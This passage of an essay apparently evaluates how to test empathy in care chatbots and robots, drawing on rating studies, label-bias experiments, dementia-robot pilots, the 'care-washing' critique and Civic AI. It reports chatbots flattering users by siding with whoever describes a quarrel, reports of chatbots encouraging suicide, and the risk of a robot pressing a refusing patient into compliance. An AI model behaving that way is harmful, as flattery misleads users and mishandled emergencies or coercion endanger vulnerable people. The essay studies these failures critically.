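| Does this last? | Months of follow-up, including the person's ties with other people | Enthusiasm after a first meeting |

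Many people need, among other things, to feel heard, so ratings from the person in need help answer the third question. They are only part of the answer, as the swindler's pleasant telephone calls to the widow showed.

### Noticing what nobody has said

Chatbots are very good at showing that they have taken in what someone wrote. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies to people seeking support online into ten "tactics", such as validating feelings or giving advice. In its first study, three language models paraphrased the person's message in 97 to 100 per cent of replies, but asked a question to learn more in only 1 to 11 per cent.

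The models' replies also followed much the same sequence. They paraphrased and validated, then gave advice and information, then usually offered more reassurance and advice. This template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies, and 60 to 83 per cent in a further sample. People's replies were more varied. A reply that would suit almost anyone is poor evidence that the model noticed anything about this person, though it can still be comforting, and nurses use stock phrases too. The models were writing a single short reply, so they may ask more questions in a real conversation.

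Some experiments leave out attentive replies. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to medical questions on an online forum. The study excluded any answer that asked the patient for more information, because it would imply that the conversation had continued. This makes the comparison tidier, but it also means that doctors could get no credit for asking the right question.

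A better test would use a need that the person has not mentioned. A nursing home resident quoted in *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* wanted the robot to see that someone was getting up unsafely and ask, "Did you forget the walker?" Researchers at the University of New Hampshire are testing a robot for people with dementia that could do something similar. According to the university, it uses cameras, motion detectors and door sensors to decide when to give a reminder. The researchers could test how well it notices needs by having an experienced carer watch recordings from the days the robot was in use and mark when the person needed help. They would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because a robot that mentioned the walker whenever anyone moved would have no misses but many false alarms.

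### Finding out who answers for it

A machine cannot take responsibility as a nurse can, so a person has to. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies of empathy in replies to patients. In two of them, a human expert checked the AI's replies and blocked any that were unsafe. This made it harder to judge the chatbot by itself, but it meant that someone was responsible for what the patients read.

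One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants had no such protection. She used a chatbot to research her medication, and later stopped taking it because she thought it was not working and was spoiling her appetite. She had told her doctor that she would do some research, but not how. Her decision may have been reasonable, but her doctor had no chance to check her reasoning. Several participants wanted to be able to share chosen conversations with a therapist or doctor. That would help if the clinician had time to read the conversations and both clinician and patient knew who was supposed to act on them.

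### Do people feel better understood?

In *An Empathy Imitation Game*, Howick, Morley and Floridi suggest that patients rate human and artificial carers on the same questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, and that researchers compare the scores. This is meant to avoid arguing about whether machines can have empathy. They expected the best machines to score higher than the worst practitioners, but not higher than the very empathic ones.

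Machines have since done better than this in writing. Of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, 13 favoured the chatbot, and the two exceptions were in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies that had usable figures gave an effect size of 0.87, or about two points on a ten-point scale. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies across four experiments. They judged the AI more compassionate than even trained crisis responders.

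These results are strong evidence about how short written replies sound to readers, but weaker evidence about care. The studies in the review mostly relied on clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, and 14 of the 15 used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. Only one used the CARE questionnaire, which is scored from 10 to 50, and in that study the chatbot led by just 1.38 points. The pooled studies all tested ChatGPT-3.5 or ChatGPT-4, so today's much more capable models may well do better.

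*Empathy on Demand* is more useful because it reports how people felt after reading a reply, not only what they thought of the writing. In this 2026 study of support for verbal harassment, people felt more heard after a language model's reply than after a human expert's (average scores of 5.43 and 4.15). They also felt more able to cope. This is a real benefit, but researchers would have to ask them again after they were next harassed to know whether they did cope.

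### What happens when people know it is a machine

Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the words from the effect of the author's name. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient who had sent in a medical question and to rate one answer. Each answer came from a physician or a chatbot, and the researchers told some readers the truth about this and misled others. The average empathy ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

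| Who wrote the answer | Readers believed it was a physician | Readers believed it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People rated the chatbot's answers higher than the doctors' under either label, but they rated the same kind of answer about 0.3 points lower when they thought a chatbot had written it. The doctors' answers also seemed much more rushed. The doctors were answering strangers on a forum, so part of the chatbot's advantage may be that it is never under time pressure.

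Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, found a similar effect in nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received an AI-written reply, which they found more empathic and supportive if they believed it came from a person. The difference was largest for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated one of the studies with a different model and analysed data from 272 people. The effect size was 0.47, compared with 0.34 in the original.

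The label does not always matter so much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to someone facing a break-up. They rated the AI's advice higher for understanding and for wanting to help, and telling them who had written it made little difference. A second experiment with 500 people found only limited evidence of a bias against AI. One likely reason is that the participants were judging advice to somebody else, whereas Rubin's participants had just described something that had happened to them. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the label still affected Ruben's readers, who were only imagining themselves as patients.

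*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) offers a better explanation than prejudice for why the label has an effect when the words are the same. When one person shows another empathy, the recipient learns something about how close they are and whether that person will be there in future. A friend who sends a kind message at midnight gives some reason to expect her at the hospital on Thursday. The same words from a chatbot give no such reason, so they are worth less to someone who needs company there.

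People also tend to choose a human when they can. In four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose who would respond to them. In the first three, they imagined a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died, and then picked from a deck accurately labelled "HUMAN" or "AI". Wenger and Cameron report in their preprint that people chose the human in about 60 per cent of trials across the studies, but rated the AI's responses higher when they chose the AI. These ratings may be biased in the AI's favour, because people who like chatbots probably chose it more often. It is also reasonable to prefer a clumsy reply from a person, for the same reason that people value a friend who will come to see them.

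### Symptoms, flattery and emergencies

The need a mental health chatbot addresses is an illness, so the best evidence of whether it helps is a change in symptoms, which shows more than ratings do. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2025 clinical trial by Heinz and colleagues, which suggested that a therapy chatbot can reduce symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. The evidence on AI companions is more mixed. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, but Zhao mentions an earlier study in which people who used companions on the website Character.AI had lower wellbeing. The Character.AI finding is a correlation, so it could mean that unhappy people use companions more.

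Ratings are especially poor at detecting flattery because people like being flattered. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants said he apologised after a chatbot told him he was in the wrong in an argument. On other occasions it agreed with him, and he went into the argument more confident, telling the other person they could ask the chatbot, which had been given only his side.

Testers could describe the same quarrel to a chatbot in two separate conversations, once from each person's side. If it tells each person that they are right, it is flattering at least one of them. But it might properly sympathise with both, so the testers would need to distinguish sympathy from agreement about who was at fault. Liu and Ishfaq recommend that chatbots make the same distinction for their users.

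A missed emergency is much rarer than flattery and much worse. Festor and colleagues mention reports of chatbots that encouraged suicide. Such a failure would hardly change an average score, and a small test would probably miss it. A chatbot that mishandled one conversation in a thousand would have about a 94 per cent chance of making no mistakes in 65 conversations, the number of questions that Ruben and colleagues used. A serious test needs thousands of conversations, including many in which the danger emerges slowly. Clinicians should judge the replies without knowing which system wrote them, and should also count false alarms.

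### Does the help change, and does it last?

Most of the rating experiments stop after one reply, so they cannot show whether a chatbot adjusts when its first attempt goes wrong. Tests of robots can make a different mistake by treating compliance as good care. UNH says that its dementia robot ensures that people comply with its prompts. This is useful if a man has just forgotten to take his tablet. But if he is refusing it because it makes him sick, a robot that keeps reminding him until he gives in would be caring for him badly. A fair test would have the same man forget on one day and refuse on another, and check whether the robot responded differently.

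In *Does Humanness Matter?*, older people and carers in Switzerland said that Pepper, a humanoid robot, could not understand subtle cues or respond properly to feelings. But a machine's lack of feeling can sometimes make things easier for patients. In *Humanoid robots for psychological assessment in mild cognitive impairment*, Pepper gave a memory and thinking test to people whose abilities had begun to decline. Eighty per cent of them said that they did not feel judged, compared with 48 per cent of those who took the test with a psychologist. A psychologist who notices that a patient is ashamed might therefore do well to let the robot take over the test.

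Much less is known about what happens over months. Berlinger (2026), in *Building a Companion*, writes that there are still no long-term datasets on how older adults or their carers use AI tools. Existing trials are mostly small. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a three-week programme that Pepper gave to eight people. They seemed to enjoy it, but the study had no control group and the pandemic ended it early. The New Hampshire robot is getting a longer trial, with five families taking part for about six months each, according to UNH.

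Larger trials have begun, and *Older people with mild cognitive impairment engaged by social robot-based intervention* (2026) reports benefits from long-term trials in several countries. In the engAGE project, older people use the Pepper robot with a tablet and a fitness tracker, while professional carers supervise and help them when needed (*Managing Cognitive Decline Through a Social Robot–Based Intervention*). Any improvement could therefore come from the robot, the exercises or regular human attention. The researchers would need a comparison group that got the same attention without the robot.

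### One pilot, question by question

A recent American pilot study is a good case for all five questions. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock, Lobaton and colleagues describe how 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a Pepper robot set up for conversation and emotional support. The team hopes such robots will help people stay in their own homes when they have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking beyond what is normal for their age.

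**Noticing.** The team says that Pepper robots can analyse tone of voice and recognise emotions. The pilot's findings come from interviews and do not show that Sava recognised a need someone had not mentioned. The team could test this by asking some participants to talk to Sava on a day when they are in pain, without mentioning the pain.

Respess and colleagues take responsibility seriously. They want the robot to weigh a person's character, the act itself and its likely consequences, and then work out what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They call this approach the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. The robot would have to decide, for example, whether someone at the door is an intruder or a neighbour who heard a fall, and when to give medicine that the patient has not asked for. The team wants the robot's reasoning to be transparent, its data to stay offline, and human partners to evaluate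 it constantly. These measures would help an investigator after a mistake, but a family would also need to know which human partner to call and whether that person could stop the robot from repeating the mistake.

Nearly all the interviewees thought a carebot would be a valuable companion for lonely older people, and one called it an "emotional support robot". Their opinions are encouraging, but they are predictions. To show that Sava reduces loneliness, the team would have to measure loneliness before and after people use it, and compare Sava with an alternative, such as a weekly visitor.

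**Responding.** Many participants worried that a robot would talk down to them or treat them like children. This may be the pilot's most useful finding, because it can be tested directly. For example, a test could check whether Sava stops calling a woman "dear" when she asks it to, and whether it also stops explaining things she already knows. The team thinks Sava could hold personalised, emotionally aware conversations, but a system can still patronise someone even if it uses their name in every sentence.

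A pilot like this cannot show what a user will think of Sava once the novelty wears off, or whether her son will visit less because she has company. The team warns that carebots might separate older people from human contact.

The pilot therefore shows more about what some people want from a carebot than about what one can do for them. This is still useful, because the participants cared most about compatibility and the quality of the conversation, which a team thinking mainly about medicine reminders might have neglected. But many of those interviewed for *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* were happier to let the robot fetch water or clean than to have it as a companion, so a robot designed for only one of these groups would not suit the other.

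### The charge of "care-washing"

AI companies increasingly describe their aims in the language of care. *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, July 2026) gives two main examples. By the article's account, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the company wants Claude to show genuine care and to attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. In June 2026, OpenAI recommended that workers who lose their jobs to AI have ways to move into care work.

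The article calls it "care-washing" when a company uses such words to disguise conduct that serves the company rather than its users. A chatbot might speak warmly while encouraging people to depend on it, or collect intimate data from a care home and call this support. The authors also fear that people who get used to "caring" machines will come to expect less of care. They find it ironic that very powerful companies, mostly run by men, borrow the moral authority of carers, who are mostly women and whom the same societies have long undervalued.

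Part of the charge is plainly right. Saying that a product cares is no evidence that it helps anyone, and a company that earns more when people use its chatbot more has a reason not to make itself unnecessary. But critics can hold a company to what it publishes. If it says that it respects users' autonomy, they can ask whether its chatbot encourages lonely people to ring their friends, and whether the company would accept the lost usage. Written principles can also change how a model behaves, since methods like Constitutional AI use them in training. And the article identifies a danger but does not show that any particular company is guilty, because it does not test any product against its maker's words.

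The paper concedes that AI can support carers and help people to be independent, and that talk of care might make carers' work more visible. It calls for minimum standards and independent oversight, and two of its authors' organisations are developing such standards for AI in caregiving. These measures are sensible even if the companies are sincere, because a sincere company can still build a chatbot that misses an emergency.

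### Letting the people affected judge

Green has also worked with Audrey Tang, a Taiwanese ambassador, on Civic AI, an approach in which the people a system affects help design and judge it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* sets out six principles. The first four are Tronto's attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The fifth, solidarity, comes from "caring with", a phase of care she added later. The sixth, symbiosis, means that a system should belong to a community and not try to grow without limit.

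In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang turned the principles into questions. What do the people closest to a problem see that institutions miss? Who is accountable, and what happens when they fail? Can outsiders check the process, and does it fail in small ways rather than large ones? Can people whom the system has harmed contest the result and force a repair? Tang wants public logs, citizen-led evaluations, and appeals that have consequences. People should also be free to leave, and every system must be able to hand over its work or shut down. In Tang's view, a system that fails any of the six principles is not ready to serve a democratic community.

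Tang's main example is a response to advertisements that used faked videos of well-known people to defraud Taiwanese internet users in 2024. The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 people at random and chose 447 by lottery to reflect the population. The 447 met online in 44 groups, where an AI transcribed and summarised the discussion but made no decisions. Tang reports that 85 per cent endorsed the main recommendations, that the rest could accept them, and that such advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year.

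Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice. The discussion may well have produced better rules and made them easier to accept, but without a comparison, nobody can tell whether rules about who can advertise and who pays for the damage would have worked just as well if officials had written them. The example is also about fraud rather than care, so it shows that citizens can help govern a technology, but not that they can judge a carebot.

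Still, Civic AI deals with a weakness in Tronto's account of responsiveness, which depends on the stronger party's willingness to listen. A nursing home could have residents, relatives and care assistants meet every month to review what its carebots had done, with the power to switch one off. They would probably notice patronising language sooner than an engineer. But a resident with advanced dementia could not take part, and her relatives and the staff might both prefer a robot that kept her quiet. Someone would have to watch how she reacted to the robot and speak for her at the meeting.
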